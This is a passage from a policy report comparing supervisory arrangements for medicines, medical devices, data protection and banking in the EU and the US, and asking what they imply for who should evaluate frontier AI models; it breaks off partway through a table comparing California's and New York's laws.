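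If the states cannot settle an objection among themselves, the case goes to the coordination group, which has 60 days to reach a consensus. If the group fails, EMA's committee for human medicines gives an opinion and the Commission makes a decision that binds every member state. A country that objected may therefore have to authorise the medicine.

### The Synthon judgment

In the Synthon case, the Court of Justice decided how closely one state may examine a medicine that another has already approved. *UK Government agrees damages for failure to grant marketing authorisation* (Cordery, 2010) sets out the facts. Denmark had approved Synthon's version of paroxetine, an antidepressant. It contained a different salt of the active substance from the original, but the Danish authority considered the two products essentially similar, so Synthon could rely on the original maker's trials. The British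 authority refused to recognise the approval because it never allowed a product with a different salt to rely on those trials.

In 2008 the Court ruled against the UK. A second state could object only on public health grounds, which the UK had not done. The Court said the procedure would lose "all meaning" if states could make recognition depend on reassessing all or part of an application.

The scientific and legal question about salts was hard, and the Court had only recently answered it in another case. Cordery explains that if the UK had been the first state to assess the product, its refusal would have been wrong but understandable. But as the second state, it had a clear duty to recognise the Danish approval, and its breach was serious enough to make it liable for damages. In October 2010 the British government announced it would pay Synthon €33.25 million, including legal costs, according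 to Hansard (2010), the official record of Parliament.

The judgment gives national authorities more reason to accept another country's assessment than to challenge it. An authority that wrongly blocks a medicine may have to compensate the company. It is much less likely to face a claim for accepting a poor assessment, and it can say that the law required it to accept. An authority with few assessors has good reason to save their time for other work. It can still raise a real safety problem, but it first has to find one in a file that another authority has already approved.

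States have more influence in the decentralised procedure than in mutual recognition, because they can comment while the reference state is still drafting its report. Advocate General Bobek, advising the Court in the later case *Astellas*, compared this to "cooking with friends" rather than "sharing meals" that someone has already prepared. The Court held in that case that states are bound once they have all agreed.

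Röttger-Wirtz points out that mutual recognition weakens accountability, because a national court can review its own authority's decision but is very unlikely to be able to review the foreign assessment behind it. Someone in Portugal who doubts a medicine that Denmark assessed would have trouble challenging the Danish report in a Portuguese court. The Portuguese parliament can question its own officials, but the law leaves them little discretion.

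### Signs of competition between authorities

*Regulating medicines in Europe*, by the sociologists Abraham and Lewis (2000), made an early and influential case that the system favours industry. They did their research in Brussels, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, and interviewed companies, regulators and consumer organisations. The book argues that the drive to approve more medicines faster for a single market had come to dominate other aims, including independence from commercial interests and the testing of drug safety. An earlier paper by Abraham and Lewis examined what competition between national agencies for companies' application fees means for public health.

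Their research covers the early years of mutual recognition, when forum shopping was easier than it is now because companies could avoid arbitration by withdrawing from states that objected. But authorities still compete for fees, and later legal scholars whom Röttger-Wirtz cites worry that authorities compete on speed and even on strictness.

Some of this competition is explicit. BASG (2026), the Austrian medicines agency, announced that Austria had ranked tenth among reference states for procedures finalised in 2025, and thanked companies for their trust. BASG's *Austria as RMS* page advertises case managers who keep procedures as short as possible, and mentions the high number that finish early. This is unusual language for a regulator. It shows that BASG wants companies' applications and competes on speed and service, but it doesn't show that BASG assesses them less rigorously.

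Companies have also concentrated their applications in a few countries. *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015) found that the reference state was the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, the UK or Sweden for 69% of the authorisations in the EU's index of such medicines. The pattern has since changed. The UK has left the EU, and Denmark led only 6% of the decentralised procedures assigned in the first half of 2025, according to the Danish Medicines Agency (2025). Germany's main authority was the reference state in 286 decentralised procedures in 2019, when authorities across the EU finalised 996.

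### What the disputes show

Ebbers and colleagues examined all 10,392 procedures finalised between 2006 and 2013. States could not settle their differences in 377 of these (3.6%) and referred them to the coordination group, which reached a consensus on 272. The other 105 went to EMA's committee. Of the 377 applications, 70 were eventually refused or withdrawn.

The share of procedures that ended in a referral fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013 and 0.8%, or about 11 cases, in 2019. Röttger-Wirtz interprets the decline as a sign of growing trust. Ebbers and colleagues mention other possible causes, including better applications, the 2006 guideline on serious risks, earlier withdrawals, and companies applying only in selected countries. Referrals would have fallen in much the same way if overworked authorities had stopped reading one another's reports closely, so the decline is weak evidence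 of whether standards rose or fell.

Most weak applications fail before a formal dispute. Companies surveyed by Ebbers and colleagues reported on 208 procedures, of which about 11% failed before any referral, while fewer than 1% of all procedures in the main study failed after one. The survey is small, since only 16 of 58 companies replied, and the association of generics makers declined to take part although generics accounted for 78% of procedures. Still, it suggests that referral statistics miss most of the cases in which a company changed its plans because an authority was strict.

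The disputes do reveal large differences between reference states.

| Reference state | Referrals, 2006–2013 | Applications that failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 | 5% |
| Germany | 68 | 9 | 13% |
| Denmark | 54 | 29 | 54% |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 | 12% |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 86 | 22 | 26% |

Denmark led 14% of the disputed applications but 41% of those that failed. Of the study's figures, this one looks most like a sign of leniency, because other states would have objected, and often won, if Danish assessors had accepted weak evidence. But the study could not count how many applications each country had led in total, so it is unclear whether Denmark's 29 failures were a high proportion. The types of medicine also differed between countries, and Synthon's case shows that other authorities are not always right when they disagree with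 Denmark.

The five popular countries together led 69% of authorisations and, by the numbers in the table, the same share of failures (48 of 70). If companies had chosen these countries because their assessors let bad applications through, the share of failures should have been higher. The comparison is rough, because the index of authorisations includes medicines from other years, and the comparison counts only the bad applications that another state caught.

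### Leniency, competence or capacity

Companies have ordinary reasons to prefer certain authorities. A careless reference state is a risk for the company too, because each of the other countries has 90 days to find what it missed, and a dispute adds months of delay. A company that wants eight countries to accept a report has reason to choose an authority whose reports they respect, which on the figures above would be Sweden or the Netherlands. It may also prefer an authority that works easily in English.

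An agency's capacity also affects forum shopping. BASG's *DCP/MRP/RUP/SRP Slots* page says that the agency accepts as many applications as its assessors can handle and allocates time slots for them. An agency that has to ration its slots has less need to attract companies by being lenient. Specialisation matters too, since BASG's *RMS Flyer 2021* (2021) reports that Austria led the EU in authorisations of herbal medicines.

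The five countries that companies favoured under mutual recognition were also prominent in the centralised procedure, where companies cannot choose the rapporteur. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark are among the nine countries that receive most of EMA's payments, and the UK was one of the main assessors before Brexit. If leniency explained why companies favoured these countries, they should do much less of the centralised work. Their prominence in both systems suggests that much of the concentration reflects where the assessors are based.

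Leniency is still possible in individual cases. The High Court's *Orion Corporation v The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2019) describes a case that resembles forum shopping. In 1998 Abbott applied for central approval of a sedative for intensive care. The committee's members were not in favour and invited Abbott to withdraw, which it did in March 2000. Later that year it applied in several countries outside the EU, including the Czech Republic, which approved the drug in 2002 and joined the EU in 2004. The Czech approval then counted under EU law. In 2016 another company relied on it, with Denmark as the reference state, to argue that protection of the original trial data had expired.

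Orion, which developed the sedative, claimed that the Czech authorities had received the same trial file that had failed to convince the central committee. The Czech authorities may have been lenient, but Abbott may simply have wanted to sell the drug in Prague. The Commission also approved the sedative in 2011, after new trials that cost Orion more than €50 million. Czech approval and doubts elsewhere are not enough to establish which assessors judged the first file correctly.

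Better data could separate these explanations.

| What to measure | If companies seek leniency | If companies seek competence or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when a company withdraws an application and tries another reference state | Weak applications succeed with little new evidence | They succeed only after the company improves them |
| Later safety problems with similar medicines | More problems where popular authorities led | As many or fewer |
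| How an authority treats applications that companies bring to it and those that EMA assigns to it | It asks less of the companies that chose it | It is equally strict with both |

The coordination group could get even more convincing evidence by randomly assigning the reference state for a sample of routine generics, then comparing the questions, refusals and later problems with those for applications where the company chose. Without such an experiment, the fairest reading is that authorities compete for applications, mainly on speed and service, but nobody has shown that this competition has made approved medicines less safe.

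### Medical devices and private certifiers

For all but the simplest medical devices, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, one of the mostly private organisations that member states authorise to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and a single certificate allows the device to be sold throughout the EU. Other member states do not get 90 days to object first, as they can with medicines, so the main protection against a careless certifier is the government that authorised it.

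The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. To save money, PIP filled many implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone in its approved design. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not check PIP's business records, which might have shown what silicone the company was buying, and it did not have the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, about 300,000 or more women worldwide had received PIP implants.

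The PIP case does not show that manufacturers pick weak certifiers, though critics often cite it as proof. PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was a large and established firm, and PIP deceived it. The old rules also required little of certifiers. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that they had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Choosing a stricter certifier would have helped only if that certifier had done more than the law required.

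In 2012, the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* tested forum shopping more directly. Reporters posed as a manufacturer and asked notified bodies in several countries about certifying an invented hip implant, modelled on a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled because too many patients needed another operation. Some of the bodies were still willing to help bring it to market. A real manufacturer could also have approached one body after another until it found a willing one. Because the hip did not exist, the investigation could not show how often bad designs reached patients. But in a market with about 80 notified bodies, a few lax ones are enough to give every manufacturer a lenient option.

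A 2017 EU regulation, which has applied to most devices since May 2021, tightened the system. National and Commission experts now jointly examine each notified body before a member state can authorise it. Notified bodies must make unannounced visits, and manufacturers need better clinical evidence. Manufacturers must also disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that another body refused, which makes it harder to try one certifier after another. For certain high-risk devices, including some implants, notified bodies must consult expert panels that EMA coordinates. These panels, which the manufacturer does not choose, give an opinion on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

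These changes made certification slower and harder to obtain. All notified bodies had to qualify again, and only about 20 had done so when the regulation began to apply. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted more than 8,000 applications and received about 2,000 certificates, while more than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were nearing expiry. Hospitals feared losing devices they relied on, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

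Diagnostic tests, such as those for infections, face a similar problem under their own regulation. Notified bodies had issued 678 new product certificates for them by early 2025, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy for device makers. About 90% of the manufacturers that used to certify their own tests now need a notified body, so most of the demand is still to come. The specialist laboratories that must check certain tests are also in short supply.

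The delays arose partly because weak certifiers were removed before enough good ones were ready. Shortages can also bring back some of the old pressure towards lax certification, because when thousands of manufacturers are waiting, a quick certifier is attractive and regulators will hesitate to close one that cuts corners. The AI Act relies on notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, so it could face the same shortage.

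### When choice lowers standards

Experience with medicines and medical devices suggests that letting companies choose which authority assesses their products is dangerous when four conditions are all present: companies can switch authorities at little cost, an authority gains when companies choose it, nobody else examines the product properly before it goes on sale, and mistakes stay hidden for so long that a lax authority keeps its reputation.

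| Condition | Medicines | Devices before the 2017 regulation | Frontier models under mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can change authority cheaply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The authority gains from being chosen | Yes, through fees | Yes, through fees | Probably, through fees or investment |
| Nobody else examines the product properly before sale | No, because other states can object | Yes | Yes, unless other states have evaluators and access |
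| Mistakes stay hidden for long | Sometimes | Often | Often |

Medicines meet the first two conditions as fully as devices did, yet they have produced no scandal comparable to PIP that anyone has traced to the choice of a reference state. The most likely reason is the third condition. Every country that will receive the medicine gets the same file and can start a process that ends in a binding decision. Leniency therefore does little to attract applicants, since other authorities may find the flaws in a weak report.

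That protection would be much weaker for frontier models, because a second authority cannot check an evaluation just by reading a file. Without its own evaluators and access to the model, the authority could hardly show a serious risk within 90 days. Under a rule like the one in Synthon, it would then have to accept the approval.

Frontier models would also be harder to assess than most of the medicines that have gone through mutual recognition. Most of those medicines were generics, which assessors compare with a medicine that doctors have used for years. States referred 3.1% of generic applications between 2006 and 2013, but 10.5% of applications with a full set of new trial data. A new frontier model is closer to the second group, because there is no older product that it only has to match.

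A company that applies for approval of a medicine chooses which countries will receive it, so a mistake by the reference state affects only those countries. An AI model usually becomes available in all 27 member states at once. If one lenient authority could approve it for all of them, even a country the provider had never approached would bear the risk.

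## Home-state supervision in data protection and banking

Under home-state supervision, a company's choice of where to put its European headquarters determines which country supervises everything it does, whereas a medicines company can pick a different reference state for each product. The EU still uses home-state supervision in data protection, though a board can overrule the home authority. Until 2014, euro-area countries also supervised their own banks, including branches abroad. They then transferred supervision of the largest banks to the European Central Bank (ECB).

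### The one-stop shop

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its one-stop shop gives a company that operates in several countries a single lead authority, in the country where the company has its main establishment. This is usually where it makes decisions about personal data.

Someone in Spain can complain about Facebook to the Spanish authority, which passes the complaint to the lead authority in Ireland. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection must explain what is wrong with the draft and why this puts people's rights at risk. If the lead authority rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each country has one vote. The Board needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if it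 cannot reach two-thirds in time. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

In an emergency, a data protection authority outside a company's home state can act on its own territory for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, did so in July 2023, when it banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising there. It fined Meta one million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. In October the European Data Protection Board told Ireland, Meta's home state, to extend the ban to all 30 countries that apply the GDPR.

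A company with no establishment in these countries has no lead authority, so any of them can investigate it.

### Ireland's caseload

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, TikTok and X all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the country's Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases. The commission had 295 staff and a budget of €29 million in 2025.

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 1,927 cross-border complaints since 2018 for which Ireland was the lead authority. Complainants had first sent two-thirds of them to an authority in another country. By the end of 2025 the Irish authority had concluded 1,519, or 79%, leaving about 400 open. It concluded 208 that year, 43% more than in 2024, but received 315 new complaints, so the backlog grew.

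Most of these complaints end in a settlement. In 2025 the Irish authority reported 163 settlements to its counterparts. A settlement may give one person their data quickly, but it does not establish whether the company treated millions of others lawfully.

Large investigations take years. The WhatsApp case described below took almost three, and an inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China took about three and a half. A dispute over a request that a user sent to Meta in 2018 reached a preliminary draft decision only in October 2025. Ireland issued seven final cross-border decisions in 2025, only one of which included a fine, and had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year.

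### When other authorities wanted more

The Board has several times made Ireland impose a much larger fine than it had proposed.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

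In the first case, WhatsApp had not properly told people how it used and shared their data. infolaw's *GDPR fines* gives the range for the fine proposed in the Irish draft. Eight authorities objected, partly because they thought the fine was too low, according to BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*. The Data Protection Commission acknowledges in its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* that the Board gave it a "clear instruction" to reassess and increase the amount.

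The Facebook dispute was also about what the law meant. The Irish regulator had accepted Meta's argument that it did not need users' consent for personalised advertising because the advertising was part of its contract with them, but the Board disagreed. Meta also received a €180 million fine over Instagram on similar grounds.

Ireland's data protection regulator wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but thought that also fining the company would be disproportionate. The European Data Protection Board insisted on a fine, and the one issued in May 2023 was the largest under the GDPR to date.

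In all of these cases, the Irish draft was much more lenient than the Board's decision. Without the Board, Meta would have paid nothing over the transfers and would have kept its legal basis for personalised advertising. The cases do not prove that every Irish draft was too lenient, because most drafts never reached the Board and the objecting authorities did not have to defend the higher fines in court.

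The Board can also demand more investigation. In the advertising cases, it told Ireland to examine how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, such as information about health or politics. Ireland sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers, but the EU's General Court ruled against Ireland in January 2025. Without such a power, a lead authority in any network of supervisors could avoid an unwelcome finding by keeping its investigation narrow.

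The Board has had no such disputes to settle recently. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that 2025 was the second year in a row without a binding decision, which the Board sees as a sign of growing consensus. Like the fall in disputes over medicines, this could also mean that authorities are checking one another's work less closely. The TikTok case supports the Board's view, since Ireland imposed a €530 million fine and no authority took the case to the Board.

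### The Irish authority's defence

Ireland has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it always protects technology companies. Critics such as noyb, an Austrian privacy group, reply that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). In 2025 the Irish authority collected €125,000, all from a public education body in Dublin.

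The authority can fairly reply that under Irish law it cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and that companies usually appeal. TikTok, for example, has appealed against its €530 million fine, and the High Court has suspended the order to stop the transfers until it hears the appeal. A central supervisor would face appeals too, but the delay still weakens deterrence, whoever is responsible for it.

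The authority also argues that it prevents harm by talking to companies before they launch products, and it recorded 498 such contacts with multinational technology firms in 2025. These talks can work well if the company is honest. During the inquiry into its data transfers, TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data in China, then disclosed in April 2025 that it had found some there.

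noyb sees too close a relationship with industry. In September 2025 it criticised the appointment of Niamh Sweeney, who had worked at Meta for nearly eight years, as one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners. An earlier career does not show how someone will decide a case, but such appointments make it harder for other countries to trust a supervisor they did not choose.

Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* puts fines across Europe in 2025 at €1.1 billion, of which Ireland and France imposed nearly 90%. Hayes Solicitors attribute this to the number of technology companies with headquarters in the two countries, which explains the Irish total better than the French one. France imposed €486 million in fines, of which €475 million came from two decisions against Google and the retailer Shein, whose European bases are in Ireland. France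 could act because the cases concerned cookies, which fall under a separate law without a one-stop shop. As a host country, France was willing to enforce against companies that Ireland normally supervises when the law allowed it.

### New deadlines and a different model for large platforms

The EU has responded to the delays with Regulation 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027 and keeps the one-stop shop but sets deadlines. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. It will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can disagree about the scope of an investigation before it is nearly finished. Under these rules, Ireland would have had to finish its draft on TikTok's data transfers by about the end of 2023, but it didn't send the draft to the other authorities until early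 2025.

The EU moved away from home-state supervision for the largest online platforms. The Commission's 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act would have let the home state act first and the Commission step in later. Many governments feared a repeat of the GDPR's delays. The final law of 2022 gave the Commission sole power over the extra duties of very large platforms and search engines, such as assessing systemic risks. The home state can enforce their other duties only if the Commission has not opened a case. Home states remain the main supervisors of smaller platforms.

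Christoph regards the Commission's work under this law as the closest precedent for the AI Office. The duties began to apply to the first platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened a case against X, followed by others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph believes these early cases persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously, even though none led to a fine in the first year.

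The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million for X, came in December 2025, almost two years after the case began. That was only a little faster than Ireland's WhatsApp investigation. Centralisation removed the disputes between authorities and the home state's interest in leniency, but investigating a large company with good lawyers still takes a long time.

### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI had no European establishment when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

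In response to the ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks, all within weeks (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). Italy then let the service return. Some of these changes also benefited people in other countries, whose authorities had not yet acted.

Formal enforcement went much worse. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations, and the Board set up a taskforce. Only Italy reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. In December 2024 it announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million for training the model on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not being open enough with users, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports.

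A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land's account of the reasoning, Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its main establishment in February 2024, nine months before Italy adopted its decision. Under a 2019 opinion of the Board, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already reached a final decision. Other authorities had sent their files to Dublin, but Italy had continued with its own case.

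OpenAI set up the Irish company four days after the data breach. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motive, and many American technology companies choose Dublin for tax and other reasons. But the ruling means a company can change its supervisor during an investigation. The EU could prevent this by letting the authority that opens a case finish it.

The Garante has also banned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and that ban was still in force in March 2026.

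Ireland's data protection authority has achieved more on AI through negotiation and court action than through fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed them almost a year later, with clearer notices, a better way to object and filters to protect personal data. In August 2024 the authority went to the High Court to stop X from training its chatbot, Grok, on European users' posts, and X agreed to permanently stop using the data. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers in relation to AI.

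Companies also show Ireland's Data Protection Commission some products before release. In February 2025, OpenAI told the authority about ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant. The authority reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment, asked for a demonstration of how the system worked internally and obtained clearer warnings for users. OpenAI launched the product in the EU in July. The authority stresses that such reviews are not approvals.

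National authorities can therefore act first, sometimes within days. But Italy's authority acted on a fault that users could see, and Ireland's mostly examined documents and explanations. Neither authority tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. Without evaluators, an authority would have had no comparable warning of such a danger.

### Why the euro area centralised bank supervision

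During the euro crisis, weak banks and weak governments weakened each other further, as governments borrowed heavily to rescue banks and banks lost money on the government bonds they held. National supervisors had reasons not to force a bank to admit its losses, because doing so could damage a large employer, cut lending to local businesses or leave taxpayers with a bill.

Spain's Bankia, a well-known example, sold shares to the public in 2011 and needed a state rescue in 2012. That June, euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into banks once a single supervisor was in place. Countries that might have to pay for another country's banks did not want to rely on that country's supervisor. Governments gave up supervisory power they had long defended because the spillovers had become so large and visible.

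Before the ECB took over banking supervision in November 2014, it worked with national authorities to check the books of 130 banks against common standards. They found that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion, and they identified €136 billion in additional problem loans. Twenty-five banks had too little capital. Some of the additional problem loans reflected a stricter common definition, so national supervisors had not necessarily missed all of them. Still, the exercise showed that banks had been reporting similar loans differently depending on who supervised them.

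The ECB now supervises a little over 110 banking groups, which hold more than four-fifths of the euro area's banking assets. A bank normally comes under ECB supervision if its assets exceed €30 billion. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller banks, and the ECB can take over supervision of any of them if necessary.

### Joint supervisory teams

The ECB supervises each large bank through a joint supervisory team, made up of its own staff and national supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. An ECB official leads the team and usually comes from a country other than the bank's home. A Spanish bank with a large Portuguese subsidiary, for example, might have a team with a Dutch leader and supervisors from Madrid and Lisbon. The national members know the local market and language but remain employees of their own authorities. Leaders change banks every few years so that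 they do not become too close to the people they supervise.

The team handles daily supervision and drafts decisions. Each draft goes to a Supervisory Board, where every participating country has a seat, and takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects.

This arrangement reduces the danger Carletti and colleagues identified, that local supervisors avoid finding problems because they dislike what the centre will do about them. The ECB's members work on the same bank and can see whether their national colleagues are looking hard enough. The protection was incomplete at first. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors found that national authorities still led most on-site inspections and few of the inspectors came from the ECB.

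### Federal and state examiners in the same American banks

Lenient supervisors are usually hard to distinguish from supervisors with better banks. The United States offers an unusually good test because federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) compared the ratings that both kinds of examiner gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

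State and federal examiners alternate every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. Because the timetable is fixed in advance, a bank in trouble cannot ask for the state examiner, and federal examiners also visit healthy banks. Both use the same scale, which runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest and covers factors including capital, loan quality and management.

| Share of rating changes | Federal examiners | State examiners |
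|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were clearly stricter, and state examiners partly reversed their assessments at the next visit. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Competition over enforcement can therefore persist even when the written rules are identical, as the theory predicts.

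The difference affected what banks did. After a federal examination, they reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits. Their lending did not grow more slowly, which is evidence against the idea that federal examiners were needlessly harsh. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal visit, so the ratings may understate the real difference.

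Banks that federal examiners had rated much more strictly than state examiners had were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of such trouble. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations cannot establish how strict a supervisor ought to be. But if the state examiners' more generous ratings had simply reflected better knowledge of healthy local banks, those banks should not have done worse.

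State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests they worried about the local economy. They were also more lenient where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study found no evidence that corruption or the hope of a job at a bank explained the difference.

A second supervisor was also more useful working alongside the first than taking turns with it. Before the rotation began, many banks had both examiners at every inspection. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks before and after the change, using similar banks under purely federal supervision as a control group. Once the examiners alternated, the state-chartered banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital.

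The study covers mostly small banks in good condition, because banks with a rating of 3 or worse leave the rotation. It provides less evidence about how states would supervise a very large company in a crisis.

### What changed under the European Central Bank

Research on Europe's move from national to central bank supervision finds both benefits and drawbacks. *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) compares lending under the two systems using 15 European credit registers, which are databases of bank loans. It reports that central supervision reduced credit to risky firms but increased it to firms that had kept up with their payments. The effects were strongest for banks in countries under financial stress, where national supervisors had the most reason to be lenient.

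*The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe* (Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, 2017) found that banks about to come under ECB supervision cut lending more than banks that would stay under national supervision. They apparently wanted to look stronger before the ECB examined them. The cuts made it harder for businesses to borrow during a weak recovery.

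*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) comes closest to weighing central against national supervision. National supervisors had treated larger banks more leniently. The ECB ended this and made banks hold more capital against loans to the same firms. But the banks' own risk models became less informative under central supervision, probably because common standards allowed less use of local knowledge. Some of the riskiest lending also moved to smaller banks that national authorities still supervised. Firms that depended on the more strictly supervised banks invested less and employed fewer people.

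A shift like the one in lending could happen under the AI Act, which also divides companies between a central supervisor and national ones. If the AI Office were much stricter than national authorities, risky uses of a model could move from the developer's own products to those of other companies. The supply of the model itself cannot move this way, because the AI Office supervises every general-purpose model on the EU market.

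### If home states supervised frontier models

If the AI Act had copied data protection law's one-stop shop, each provider's home authority would evaluate its models for the whole Union. Under that law's test for the home authority, the following countries would probably be responsible for the main providers.

| Home state | Providers |
|---|---|
| Ireland | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (through X) |
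| Luxembourg | Amazon |
| France | Mistral AI |
| None, unless the company opens a European base | DeepSeek |

Ireland would supervise six of the eight providers with a clear home state, so home-state supervision would create something close to a central supervisor in Dublin instead of spreading expertise across 27 countries. However, that supervisor would answer to Irish taxpayers rather than to the whole Union.

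The workload would be very uneven. If each provider released three major models a year, and each evaluation took the Code of Practice's 20 business days, Ireland would have 360 business days of testing a year, more than one team could handle. Luxembourg and France would have 60 each. They would need equally skilled teams but have much less work for them, and specialists who test only one company's models would learn less than those who can compare several.

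The data protection record gives some reason for hope about Ireland. Its authority has taken X to court, got Meta to change its plans and fined TikTok heavily. But it became known for large fines partly because other authorities kept objecting when it proposed small ones. They could object because they could read the Irish draft and disagree with its legal reasoning or the size of the fine, whereas reading a draft would seldom be enough to challenge a model evaluation.

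American experience suggests that supervisors would be most tempted to be lenient when jobs were at risk. Ireland depends heavily on foreign technology companies, and France would have to judge Mistral, its leading AI developer. Either country's supervisor could hesitate to withdraw a model during a downturn, even if its staff were honest and skilled.

Speed would be another problem. The new GDPR deadlines allow up to 27 months for a draft decision in a complex case, and a provider may release several generations of models in that time. Ireland opened an inquiry into the training of Grok in April 2025 and was still at the early stage of gathering information at the end of the year.

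Home supervisors might make up for some of this if they knew more about the companies. A French supervisor could visit Mistral's researchers in Paris. But most of the people who train and test American models work in the United States, so a Dublin office may have few people besides lawyers, sales staff and some engineers. Home supervisors of AI companies would therefore mostly lack the local knowledge that is lost when bank supervision is centralised.

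Joint teams would suit frontier models better than either a pure home-state system or a central office working alone. For example, an AI Office official could lead the evaluation of a Mistral model, with a deputy from outside France and specialists from several countries. The AI Office can already borrow national experts, but the Act does not require it to form such teams.

The AI Act also lacks the GDPR's emergency power. Under that power, Norway could act against Meta for three months while Ireland remained the lead authority, and the Board then had to consider whether Norway was right. A national authority that discovers a dangerous fault in a general-purpose model can only ask the Commission to act. The EU could let such an authority suspend a model on its own territory for a few weeks. The authority would have to send its evidence to the AI Office at once, and the suspension would lapse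 unless the Office confirmed it. Providers would fear separate suspensions in 27 member states, so the threshold for suspending a model would have to be high. But a slow or mistaken central supervisor would have to respond to the evidence within weeks.

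## State and federal oversight of frontier models in the United States

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026, so American states can act against the developers of these models themselves, unlike national authorities in the EU. California enacted the first state law on frontier models in September 2025. New York followed that December, and Illinois has since enacted one. Federal officials test some models, but they cannot require developers to take part.

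### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws share most of their definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

Both laws cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have extra duties under EU law but none under either state law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as large and have additional duties. Companies that only build products on someone else's model have no duties under either law.

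The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

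A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it looks for dangerous abilities, judges its safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

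| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
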